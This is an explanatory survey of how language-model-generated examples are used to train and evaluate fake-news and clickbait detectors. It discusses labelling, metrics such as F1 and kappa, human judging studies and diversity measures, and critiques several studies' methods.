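# Training fake-news and clickbait detectors on examples written by language models

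## What the detectors do and why their builders want generated examples

A fake-news detector labels the text of a news item as real or fake. A clickbait detector labels headlines, and the short social-media posts that link to articles, as clickbait or not. Both are classifiers that learn their rules from labelled examples, which are texts already marked with the correct answer. These examples are scarce, especially those of fake news. Since large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that write text on request) came into general use, researchers have used them to write more examples.

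A *generated example* is a labeled training text written by a language model. Most have a *seed*, the existing article or headline the model worked from. *Augmentation* is adding generated or altered examples to an existing training set.

### How a detector learns

*Generate First, Then Sample* (Tong, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common design. The article first goes through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns a passage into a long list of numbers, a vector h, and doesn't generate text. Because Google trained it on a lot of ordinary writing, passages with similar wording and meaning tend to get similar vectors. A classification layer then multiplies the vector by a table of weights W and adds constants b, and the softmax function turns the result into two probabilities that sum to one, the first for real and the second for fake.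 In symbols, ŷ = softmax(W·h + b).

The weights of that last layer start out arbitrary. For each training example the program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. An optimiser then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process runs through the whole training set several times, ten in this case. Many builders also let the optimiser change the weights inside BERT, but others keep those weights fixed, as *MDFEND* (Nan, Cao and colleagues, 2021) does.

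The detector has only the words and looks nothing up. In training, it learns whatever patterns in those words separate the two sets of examples, whether or not the patterns are related to truth.

A detector's score on its training examples would mostly measure memory, so builders set some labelled texts aside. They use a validation set to choose settings and a held-out test set for the final score. Test articles can easily end up in the training set too. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure*, audited a popular corpus of about 45,000 articles and found that, under a careless random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. To prevent such overlap, the organisers of a 2017 competition for clickbait detectors kept 18,979 labelled tweets private and made entrants submit working software instead of predictions (Potthast and Hagen, 2018, *The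 Clickbait Challenge 2017*).

### Falsehood and bait

Fake news contains false claims, usually deliberate ones, so the label depends on whether the text matches the facts. The clickbait label depends on how a headline entices readers and, in many definitions, on whether the article delivers what the headline promises.

In *Te Ahorré Un Click*, Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) want to drop the second half of that definition. They define clickbait as headlines and teasers that deliberately leave out information to make readers curious enough to click. One of their examples is a headline that invites the reader to find out the day's price of Argentina's unofficial dollar. Nothing in it is false, and the linked article does give the price, 145 pesos, but it is still clickbait because the headline could have included that number.

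Potthast and Hagen define clickbait more broadly, as messages that entice at the expense of being informative and objective, which includes exaggeration as well as omission. *Click it or Leave it* (2026) distinguishes information bait, which exploits curiosity, from rage bait, which provokes outrage. An outrageous headline that withholds no information may well be rage bait, but it falls outside the definition in *Te Ahorré Un Click*. A detector trained under one definition will therefore appear to make mistakes when tested under another.

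Annotators still have to use judgment even when the definition of clickbait is strict. Mordecki and colleagues label as clickbait a headline saying that an unnamed Real Madrid player had tested positive for coronavirus before a match, because by November 2020 matches went ahead anyway and the news was which player would miss the match. They don't apply the label to a nearly identical headline from June 2020 about an unnamed golfer, because a first case at a tournament was news in itself.

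### Where labels come from

The most careful labels for fake news come from fact-checkers. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) provides two datasets with such labels. The PolitiFact dataset has 432 fake and 624 real articles on political news, assessed by journalists and subject experts at the American site of the same name. The GossipCop dataset has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles on celebrity news. Its fake articles come from a website that rated entertainment stories from 0 to 10. Nan and colleagues built a Chinese dataset, Weibo21, from 4,488 fake and 4,640 real Sina Weibo posts, dated December 2014 to March 2021 and covering nine subjects. Weibo's moderation centre had judged the fake posts, and a verification service called NewsVerify had confirmed the real ones.

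Many experiments use data from GossipCop, a site that existed to expose false stories. Shu and colleagues counted every story the site rated below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of its stories fell below that line, so the researchers took their real news from another outlet, E! Online, and counted everything it published as real. This means the real articles were labelled by publisher rather than checked individually, as the fake ones were. GossipCop also didn't link to the stories it debunked, so the researchers removed the denials from its headlines and searched the web for the likely originals, a step that can bring in the wrong article.

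Labelling articles by outlet takes little effort and scales well, but Verma's audit shows how it can fail. In the corpus he examined, all the real articles came from one newswire, Reuters, and all the fakes came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's subject tag, without the text, got every label right. Removing the tags, the agency's name and the duplicates barely lowered the scores of ordinary detectors, because the house styles still differed. House style here is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

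Clickbait datasets have the same weakness when builders label whole outlets as respectable or baiting, or collect examples from forums that exist to mock clickbait. The alternative is to sample headlines and have people judge each one. For the 2017 competition, five crowd workers graded each of 38,517 tweets from 27 publishers on a four-step scale. They agreed poorly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21, and rose to 0.36 when the organisers merged the four grades into two. Trained experts had reached only 0.35 on an earlier corpus, so the disagreement seems to come more from the concept of clickbait than from careless workers. Mordecki and colleagues reached 0.825 on 3,500 Spanish-language tweets with their tighter definition, though two of their three annotators had written the definition.

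### Why fake examples run short

Checking a story takes a person with time and expertise. In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) add that much of what circulates is misleading without being plainly false, which makes verdicts inconsistent. They also write that false stories change so quickly that a labelled collection goes out of date.

The number of active fact-checking projects is also falling. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from a high of 464 in 2024; ten opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The decline is modest, and PolitiFact (2026) notes that fact-checkers still work in 116 countries. But in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of the organisations surveyed described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Meta's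 fact-checking programme supplied 34.3% of their revenue on average, down from 45.5% a year earlier.

The standard datasets are getting old. *Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict* (2025) trains its detectors on GossipCop's celebrity gossip articles from 2000 to 2017 and tests them on articles from 2018, which were seven years old when the paper was published.

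Another problem is class imbalance, where one label is much more common than the other. Tong and colleagues' study, which rewrites known fakes in new styles, uses a GossipCop training split with 2,878 real articles and 1,006 fake ones. A detector that leans towards "real" will be right most of the time on such data, so training reinforces that bias. The imbalance depends partly on how people collect the data. In the same study's Weibo21 split, fakes outnumber real items by 2,873 to 2,331, but some topics still have few fakes, with only 93 in the science section.

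### How the scores work

Suppose a test set has 80 real articles and 20 fake ones, and a detector catches 12 of the fakes but wrongly flags 4 real articles.

| | Labelled fake | Labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fake articles | 12 | 8 |
| 80 real articles | 4 | 76 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here 88 of 100, or 0.88. Precision on fakes is the share of flagged articles that are fake, 12 of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector caught, 12 of 20, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The same formula gives 0.93 for the real class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.80.

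The detector missed two fakes in every five, even though its accuracy looks respectable. A program that labels everything "real" would have an accuracy of 0.80 on this test without catching any fakes. Its F1 on fakes would be 0 and its macro-F1 0.44. Opitz (2024) stresses in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that accuracy depends on how common each class is in the test data.

Published results show the effect. One entry in the 2017 clickbait competition had an accuracy of 0.764 but a recall of 0.012, so it found roughly one clickbait post in eighty. Tong and colleagues used a plain BERT detector, trained without generated examples, for comparison on GossipCop. It scored 0.862 for accuracy, 0.916 for F1 on real news and 0.615 for F1 on fakes. Their test set has 1,024 real articles and 234 fakes, so labelling every article "real" would give an accuracy of 0.814. The scores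 imply that BERT caught about 140 of the 234 fakes.

In a two-class test, macro-F1 can never exceed accuracy, which gives a quick check on any printed table. If c is the number of correct labels in a class and e is the total number of errors, the F1 of that class is 2c / (2c + e). Replacing c with the average of the two classes' correct counts gives accuracy. In the example, the average of 12 and 76 is 44 and there are 12 errors, so accuracy is 88/100, or 0.88. Because the curve 2c / (2c + e) flattens as c grows, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is macro-F1, cannot be higher than the curve's value at the average count, which is accuracy. The two measures are equal only when both classes have the same number of correct labels or when there are no errors.

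Opitz points out that some papers use "macro-F1" for a different quantity, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The bound does not hold under that definition. With 10 fake and 90 real articles, a detector that catches every fake but flags 40 real articles has an accuracy of 0.60 and a score of 0.68 under that definition.

All these measures depend on a cut-off, the probability above which the detector flags an article. AUC doesn't need a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive example, such as a fake article, gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Three detectors trained on Verma's outlet-labelled corpus had an F1 of 0.98 or higher on that corpus. When Verma applied them to LIAR, a set of short political statements that PolitiFact had rated individually, their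 AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

### Truth and authorship

A detector trained on generated examples might also pick up on *provenance*, which is whether a person or a model wrote the text. Provenance is independent of whether the text is true, but Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, observe that much earlier work counted any machine-written article as fake. That was a fair approximation while forgers were the main users of language models, but news agencies now use them to draft and polish true reports.

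Su and colleagues therefore sort news into four categories by authorship and truth. Starting from GossipCop, they used ChatGPT to fill the two machine categories, and ended with 8,168 human real articles, 4,084 human fake, 4,169 machine real and 4,084 machine fake. The machine real articles are paraphrases of true ones, so their label is accurate only if the paraphrase is faithful. *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu* (2024) splits the four-way classification into two yes-or-no questions, whether a machine wrote the article and whether it is true, and trains a separate classifier for each.

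Ordinary training sets, such as the original GossipCop, contain real and fake articles written by people. If a builder adds only generated fakes, every machine-written text in the set is fake, and the detector can learn the shortcut of labeling any machine-written text as fake.

### What a generated example has to do

Above all, a generated example must have the right label. A rewritten text must still deserve the label of its seed, a condition called *label preservation*. If a model paraphrases a false story and softens the false claim into a rumour, or corrects it, the result may no longer be fake, but it still enters the training set labelled as fake. Tong and colleagues instruct their model to keep the meaning of the seed, which is sensible, but the output still has to be checked. A clickbait headline can lose its label even when the rewrite keeps every fact intact. If the rewrite names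 the Real Madrid player, the headline no longer withholds the detail that made it clickbait. When a model turns a true article into a false one, the label has to change, and somebody must confirm that the altered fact appears in the finished text. Sittar and colleagues measure this and call it correctness.

The example should also resemble the text the detector will be used on. Polished agency prose is poor preparation for hasty posts on Weibo, even if its labels are accurate. But a near-copy of the seed adds nothing new to the training set, even though it keeps the label and looks authentic. The further a model moves from its seed, the more it can add, and the greater the risk that the label no longer fits. *Addressing data scarcity in multilingual fake news detection* (2025) used Llama 3 to generate examples for BERT-based detectors on two multilingual datasets. Showing Llama 3 a few sample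 articles generally brought its output closer to the original news, but the effect on detection was inconsistent.

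## What human judges say about generated samples

In FakeGPT (2023, revised 2024), Huang and Sun had people read fake news generated by ChatGPT. They claim the samples are high quality, but they didn't ask anyone about diversity or train a detector on the samples. Nofar, Portal and colleagues, who built a dataset of generated clickbait headlines, nevertheless cite FakeGPT in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) as evidence that such samples help detectors. They write that its human evaluation showed "high quality and diversity" and that the samples effectively augmented the training data. Their reference list omits FakeGPT, which makes the claim hard to trace.

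### What FakeGPT tested

Huang and Sun ran their experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and compared four ways of prompting. In two, ChatGPT rewrites an existing text, either changing its main meaning or turning it into fiction. In the other two, the user chooses a story and ChatGPT reports it as news, in one request or over several turns of conversation. Huang and Sun note that users can't control what the rewriting methods produce. This matters for training data because changing a text's meaning doesn't necessarily make it false.

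Part of the evidence for the samples' quality is ChatGPT's own assessment of them. This evidence is weak because ChatGPT often mislabeled news items elsewhere in the study. When Huang and Sun asked it, with a plain prompt, to label existing news items real or fake, its accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.795 across the datasets. Half the items were fake, so guessing would have scored 0.5. ChatGPT also tended to label fake items as real.

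For their human evaluation, Huang and Sun gave each respondent a questionnaire with five items, drawn from a mix of randomly chosen ChatGPT fakes and real news from social media. Respondents had to rely on intuition and look nothing up. They labelled each item either "real news" or one of six kinds of fake news, such as news that contradicts common sense or news without credible sources. This layout may have biased answers towards "fake", since someone choosing at random would pick a fake option six times in seven.

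Huang and Sun concluded that some prompts let ChatGPT write deceptive fake news, and a questionnaire like theirs can support that conclusion. It had no question about whether the samples differed from one another, and five items would have been too few to judge that. The detection experiments didn't measure diversity among generated samples either, because they used ChatGPT to classify 5,200 items from nine existing public datasets. FakeGPT is therefore evidence on whether ChatGPT's fakes could pass as news with casual readers in 2023, but it has no results on diversity or augmentation.

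### Four meanings of quality

When researchers call generated news "high quality", they may mean any of four things:

- **Fluency:** the text is grammatical and easy to read.
- **Believability:** readers take it for real news. Some studies also ask whether readers take it for human writing, which is a question about provenance.
- **Correctness of the label:** a text in the "fake" pile does contain a false claim.
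- **Fit to the requested style:** a model that was supposed to write satire wrote satire.

A text can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. If a model smoothly paraphrases a true report and the builder labels the result fake, a judge would find the text fluent and believable, but the detector would be trained on a wrong label. Suppose instead that the builder wants hasty social-media rumours, and the model writes a false one in capitals with two spelling mistakes. A judge might give it low marks for fluency and find it unbelievable, even though the label is right and the style is what the builder asked for.

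For a training set, what matters most is whether each generated sample has the correct label. Most studies with human judges measure believability instead, because they were designed to test whether generated news can deceive the public. Their results are still cited in support of augmentation, so the details of what the judges did are important.

### Telling fake from real

*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition that Pennsylvania State University ran in spring 2024 to write convincing fake news with language models. The 110 students, staff and faculty who entered submitted 252 stories, and most entrants used ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Entrants also had to explain in writing why each story was false. Many studies lack such a check on their labels, although Wang and colleagues concede that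 a few stories may be borderline or may yet come true.

Another 84 people then each read 18 stories, nine fake and nine real, and marked each one as fake or real without using the internet. Three people judged each fake story. The real stories came from a pool of 35 that the organisers had picked from outlets such as *The New York Times* and CNN, choosing unusual ones so that the judges wouldn't already know them.

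The judges recognised about 60% of the fake stories, where guessing would give 50%. This slightly overstates their ability to tell fake from real, because they also called at least 40% of the real stories fake. The 40% is inferred from a comparison with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, which Wang and colleagues tested on the same stories. GPT-4o did no better than the judges on fakes, but it was 68% better at recognising real news. Since it can't have recognised more than all of the real stories, the judges recognised on average at most 1/1.68 of them, or about 60%.

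Wang and colleagues attribute this suspicion to the judges knowing they were looking for fakes. The same problem affects the FakeGPT questionnaire, which was presented as a fake-news investigation. People who come across a story in a news feed get no such warning and would probably catch fewer fakes, but also reject fewer true reports.

Believability also depends on who is judging. On fake local news without pictures, the Penn State judges caught 67% of the stories and GPT-4o only 29%, presumably because the judges knew the area. On stories that the entrants had revised by hand, people caught 38% and GPT-4o caught 77%. There were only 13 of these revised stories, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a builder who replaces human judges with a model can't assume that the model will reject the same texts. The human judges also weren't typical readers. Of the 84 judges, 81 were undergraduate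 or graduate students, and 62 used generative AI at least once a week.

People also put more work into the competition stories than into most training examples. Entrants refined about 22% of the stories over a series of prompts, and there was prize money for the most persuasive. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 300 political fakes that ChatGPT had written with little human guidance. GPT-4o recognised 77% of those, compared with 60% of all the competition stories and 65% of the political ones. Generating thousands of training examples automatically is likely to produce texts more like the 300 ChatGPT fakes.

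### Telling machine from human

The Penn State judges decided only whether a story was fake or real. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) ask about truth and origin separately. Participants on their website, JudgeGPT, read a short news text and set three sliders, each running from 0 to 100, for whether a machine or a person wrote the text, whether the news is fake or legitimate, and how familiar the topic is. These ratings match the four-way split, because a participant can call a text both machine-written and true.

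Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants. The generated texts came from six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and Gemma and Mistral with 7 billion each. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and 7 billion is small.) Participants rated texts on a scale from 0 (machine) to 1 (human), and every model's average score fell between 0.44 and 0.55. They didn't rate the small models' texts as significantly more machine-like than GPT-4o's. This suggests that someone building a detector on a budget could use a small, freely available model to write text that readers don't recognise as generated.

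Loth and colleagues' main finding is that participants couldn't reliably tell machine text from human text, as the difference in source scores was not significant (p = 0.38). Participants made 2,318 judgments, but about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments had the same mix, only about 46 of them concerned human writing. With so few, the comparison could easily miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so the result rules out a large difference but not a modest one. Loth and colleagues designed the set of texts mainly to compare models with each other, and they acknowledge that a balanced set would be better.

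Loth and colleagues also looked at how judgments changed as people worked through the texts. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". They interpret this as learning followed by fatigue. That is plausible, but at most 42 people can have gone past 30 items if all 1,054 participants judged at least one text. Those first judgments leave 1,264 of the 2,318 total, and each person who went past 30 items made at least 30 of the remainder. The published figures also conflict. The paper reports 5 to 87 items per person, with a median of 12, but 1,054 people judging at least five items each would have made at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the stated total.

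Scores also varied with the judge's temperament and experience. Clustering participants by average score produced one group that distrusted nearly everything and another that trusted nearly everything. People who said they knew more about fake news judged the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Two studies that recruit different mixes of sceptical and trusting readers could therefore get quite different believability scores for the same generated text.

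### Checking labels and style

Chong, Tang and Tung (2025), in *MPCG*, asked judges about all four kinds of quality, or close equivalents. They had an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrite PolitiFact-checked claims from the viewpoint of a Democrat, a Republican or a political moderate. They used a version without the usual safety training because the standard one often refused. The model rewrote the claims in three rounds, with earlier rewrites available from the second round on. They asked for claims of no more than 20 words.

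Thirty university graduates familiar with American politics then judged 363 of the rewritten claims. They used five-point scales for consistency with the persona, relevance to the sources, fluency and factual accuracy, and labelled each claim true, half-true or false. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the same questions.

Human judges and GPT-4o-mini both gave high marks for fluency, but GPT-4o-mini's were higher. It rated 231 claims "excellent" and only 2 "adequate", while the people rated 147 excellent and 49 adequate. People also rated more claims as only somewhat consistent with their persona, 62 compared with GPT-4o-mini's 10. Though fluent, the rewrites differed from their seeds in reading level. By a standard readability formula, the median original claim was at about a ninth-grade level, while the rewrites were at a college level, with medians from 14.0 to 14.9.

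Chong and colleagues designed MPCG to simulate how misinformation evolves, but the human judges labelled only 48 of its 363 claims false, about 13%. GPT-4o-mini labelled 25 false. One likely reason is that the prompt asks for a persuasive claim that is still "factually coherent". Some of the original claims were also true or half-true. A detector builder who assumed that a misinformation generator produces only fake claims would mislabel most of these.

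Chong and colleagues don't make that assumption. They have another copy of Llama 3.1 label each claim against PolitiFact's evidence. The detector that did best on the original claims scored a macro-F1 of 0.717 on them but only 0.361 on the first round of rewrites, close to guessing among three labels. Some of that drop may come from the detector's mistakes and some from wrong labels by Llama, and the scores alone don't show how much comes from each. Chong and colleagues list the lack of expert labels as a limitation.

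Some of the claims may have no correct label. In an automatic check of 300 claims, GPT-4o-mini classified 231 as verifiable, 203 of them only with a web search, and the remaining 23% as unverifiable. One sample claim is that Rhode Islanders deserve an honest vote on same-sex marriage instead of flawed polls. It is fluent and suits its Democratic persona, but it is mostly an opinion.

The questionnaire's layout may also have affected the ratings. The published copy shows the question about factual accuracy above both the accuracy scale and the fluency scale, and shows the evidence only beside the fluency scale. If the live form had the same layout, people rated accuracy without seeing the evidence.

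In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) checked more directly whether a generated text keeps the falsehood it is supposed to contain. Their dataset, MINT, has 10,278 misleading passages and was built to test whether false context misleads AI agents, not to train detectors. For each of 1,142 questions, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote a short "false fact" that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including clickbait, rumour, satire and propaganda.

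Three annotators read each of 385 passages and answered "yes", "no" or "unclear" to two questions, whether the passage kept the false fact and whether it matched the style. A majority said yes to the first for 75.8% of the passages and to the second for 79.2%. When a model rewrites a known fake, it may remove the false fact, and the "fake" label might then be wrong. When it rewrites true news, it may introduce a falsehood, and Su and colleagues had annotators check their paraphrases of real articles.

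A rewrite can faithfully keep a "false fact" that was never false. One MINT question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). Llama's "false fact" was that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which often confuses travellers about the codes. This may mislead a reader, but it doesn't contradict the right answer. An annotator could still correctly mark a rewrite of it as faithful, because the guidelines told annotators to ignore whether the original answer was right.

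Becker and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. Both models agreed that it did for only 26.9% of the passages about factual questions and 37.3% of those about moral judgments. Part of the gap between these figures and the human figure of 75.8% comes from requiring both models to agree. GPT-OSS alone passed 57.5% of the factual passages, and GLM alone passed 30.3%. Even so, someone building a detector who saw only the human figure would have far too much confidence in the labels.

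Of the plain false facts written for the factual questions, both model judges passed 28.1% of Llama 3.3's, 51.0% of GPT-OSS's and 80.7% of GLM's. GPT-OSS and GLM were also the judges and may have favoured their own writing, but the range is wide enough that a label check on one generator is weak evidence about another.

### How far judges agree

A rating is more useful if another judge would give the same one. Chong and colleagues had one human evaluation for each of 363 claims, so they can't measure agreement between judges. Becker and colleagues do report agreement between their judges, using kappa.

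Kappa compares how often judges agree, for example on whether a passage keeps its false fact, with how often they would agree by chance.

| | Judge B: keeps it | Judge B: doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: keeps it | 70 | 10 |
| Judge A: doesn't | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. But each judge says "keeps it" 80% of the time. If they answered at random with those habits, both would say "keeps it" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the passages and both would say "doesn't" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

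κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each judge had split the passages evenly, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. So kappa can be low despite high agreement when the same answer is right for nearly all the texts.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges by counting the pairs that agree. In the MINT audit, it was 0.24 for whether a passage kept the false fact and 0.26 for whether it matched the style. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are commonly called "fair". On the false fact, all three annotators agreed on 56.4% of the passages, exactly two agreed on another 35.0%, and all three differed on the rest. When exactly two agree, one of the three pairs matches, so the average pair agreed 0.564 + 0.350/3 = 0.68 of the time. A kappa of 0.24 then implies that chance would have given about 0.58, only ten percentage points less.

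Becker and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a similar coefficient, which was 0.07 on both questions. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are normally almost equal when labels are unordered and every passage has three ratings, so the gap between them here probably reflects a difference in the calculations.

The annotators were computer science students with experience in language processing, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the low agreement. Becker and colleagues point out that a passage can mix styles and the boundaries between styles are vague. The same difficulty arose with human-written tweets in the 2017 clickbait competition. A majority vote gives each passage a definite answer, but three other annotators might well have chosen differently on many passages. The 385 passages also came from only 60 questions. Rewrites of one badly chosen fact will tend to fail together, so the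 sample contains less independent information than its size suggests.

### What a judge of single texts can't see

All of these studies collect ratings of individual texts, and they usually report the average. Because each rating depends on only one text, the average doesn't measure whether the texts resemble each other. If a builder replaced 999 of 1,000 generated articles with copies of the one that judges liked best, the average rating would rise, but the training set would be nearly worthless.

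Judges who read several texts might notice some repetition, but they read too few to detect it reliably. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 articles, 20 on each of 50 storylines. A judge who reads five at random has about an 18% chance of meeting any storyline twice. Even then, the judge can't record the repetition if the only question on the form is whether each article is real. Researchers could show judges whole batches and ask how varied they are, but a batch large enough to reveal the pattern may be more than people can read carefully. Loth and colleagues' participants seemed to tire after about 30 short texts. Variety is easier to measure numerically over the whole set.

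Believability ratings also don't measure how much a detector would learn from an example. A detector learns most from examples it currently gets wrong. If it already gives a generated fake a very high probability of being fake, training on that article barely changes its weights, however many people the article fooled.

A fake may sometimes be a poor training example because it is so believable. If someone changed the number of injured in a true report on a factory fire from 3 to 30, most readers would accept it. But a detector that only reads the text can't tell which number is right, and the rest of the article looks like honest reporting, so the detector can learn little about falsehood from it. If a language model also rewrote the article, the clearest remaining signal may be that a machine wrote it. A crude fake with an emotional headline and no sources might fool nobody and still be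 a better training example, if that is the kind of fake the detector will encounter in use.

Believable examples may still help train detectors, since real forgers also try to be believable. These studies can't show whether they do, because none trained a detector on the texts that people had judged. A direct test would train one detector on highly rated examples and another on the same number of poorly rated ones, with equally reliable labels, and compare the two on human-written news.

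## Automatic measures of quality and variety

Researchers measure quality and variety automatically by counting shared words, comparing *embeddings* (the vectors an encoder such as BERT produces), or using a language model to score the texts.

### Repeated words

The simplest measure of variety is distinct-n:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

The score is 1 when no sequence repeats, and it falls as repetition increases. *CogniDir* (2025), which generates misleading reader comments to make fake-news detectors more robust, reports it for single words, pairs and triples. Here are two invented sets of headlines to score by word pairs:

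| Shared template | No shared template |
|---|---|
| Experts warn of new risks in schools | Flood closes two schools in northern Kenya |
| Experts warn of new risks in hospitals | Hospital staff vote to strike over pay |
| Experts warn of new risks in airports | Airport loses luggage of an entire orchestra |

Each headline has seven words, which make six pairs of adjacent words, so each set has 18 pairs. In the left-hand set, five pairs appear in all three headlines and only the last pair changes, so there are 5 + 3 = 8 different pairs and distinct-2 is 8/18, or 0.44. In the right-hand set, all 18 pairs are different and the score is 1.00. But no word appears twice in that set, so its 21 words would still score 1.00 if they were shuffled into nonsense.

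Distinct-n also depends on how much text there is. If a generator filled the "Experts warn" template 1,000 times with 1,000 different last words, the score would drop from 0.44 to 1,005/6,000, or 0.17, though the template would be no more repetitive. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows the same effect in journalists' writing. It adds distinct-1 through distinct-4 into a score with a maximum of 4. News articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, and human-written summaries averaging 52 words scored 3.16. One remedy is to cut all texts to the same length. *SPA* (2026) drops texts under 100 words and trims the rest to exactly 100 before scoring them.

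Self-BLEU measures overlap between samples. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's sequences of one to four words also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the generated set as the references:

self-BLEU = average of BLEU(text, all the other texts)

Higher values mean more repetition. In the template set, each headline shares 6 of its 7 words, 5 of its 6 word pairs, 4 of its 5 three-word sequences and 3 of its 4 four-word sequences with the others. BLEU multiplies these four shares and takes the fourth root of the product, which gives 0.81. The other set scores 0, and would still score 0 after shuffling.

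Self-BLEU compares every text with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts, and 10,000 articles make about 50 million pairs. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls it intractable for large collections. A faster alternative is to compress the whole set with a program such as gzip and divide the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well and gets a high ratio. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that this ratio closely tracks most other word-counting scores, though not self-BLEU, and recommends reporting both the ratio and self-BLEU.

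### Distances between embeddings

Two headlines can tell the same story without sharing a word. To catch this, researchers compare the headlines' embeddings, a and b, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, cos(a, b), is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and the distance between them is 1 − cos(a, b). The average distance over all pairs of texts measures how varied the set is. Paraphrases lower this average and new topics raise it, but garbled or irrelevant texts can raise it too, because their embeddings tend to lie far from the rest.

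*MetaSynth* (2025) also reports the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, which exposes duplicates much better than the average distance over all pairs. If a builder copies each of 500 very different articles once, the average distance to the nearest neighbour falls to zero. The average over all pairs falls by only about 0.1%, because each article is identical to just one of the 999 others.

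### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular language model. For a text of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(word | the words before it))

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Stock phrases lower perplexity, while unfamiliar names, original wording and nonsense all raise it. A low score can therefore mean fluent prose or dull prose, and scores from different models aren't comparable.

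### Similarity to the seed and to real news

The simplest way to check how far a rewrite has moved from its seed is to compute the cosine similarity between their embeddings. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (2025) compares generated news items with their human-written counterparts this way. BERTScore instead matches each word in one text to the word with the most similar embedding in the other, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages with the F1 formula.

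High similarity to the seed doesn't guarantee that a generated text keeps the seed's label. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three language models paraphrase real and fake COVID-19 news and compared the tone before and after. They scored tone as positive minus negative sentiment, from −1 to 1. The score moved by more than 0.5 in about 6.9% of the GPT paraphrases, and many texts whose tone shifted still had high BERTScores. Changing one number in a long article would probably move BERTScore even less, though it could turn a true report into a false one.

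Other measures compare generated texts with real texts in general. *CogniDir* averages the embeddings of the real comments to find their centre, then measures how far each generated comment lies from it. Its three kinds of generated comment were on average 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations farther from the centre than the real ones, which is fairly close. But this measure, like an average rating from human judges, doesn't detect repetition.

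A generated text can also be close to real data because the model copied it. *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy* (2026), a study of generated clinical reports, checks for copying using the distance from each generated report to the nearest real one and a "plagiarism rate", the share of generated reports too similar to a real one. If a detector's training examples are generated from seeds in the test set, copying puts close paraphrases of test articles in the training set and inflates the final score.

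Even measures that compare whole sets of text can disagree. *SynthTextEval* (2025) evaluated two generated datasets that scored about as well as real text on Fréchet distance, which compares the centre and spread of the embeddings. Both scored worse than real text on perplexity and on MAUVE, which also compares the two distributions.

### Generated headlines compared with real journalism

Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode (2025), in *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset*, applied several of these measures to one set of headlines. They had Llama 3 write 510 negative headlines in 58 categories and repeatedly asked it for more variety. Only 467 were unique, and the categories "News" and "Government" each had only three distinct headlines out of ten. They compared the set with MN-DS, a published collection of human-written headlines, and with 66 current headlines from a news website.

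| Measure | Generated | Current news | Short MN-DS headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to closest current headline | 0.281 | – | 0.276 |
| BERTScore against MN-DS | 0.509 | 0.489 | – |
| Proper nouns, share of words | 0.5% | 15.4% | – |
| Reading level, US school grade | 12.8 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
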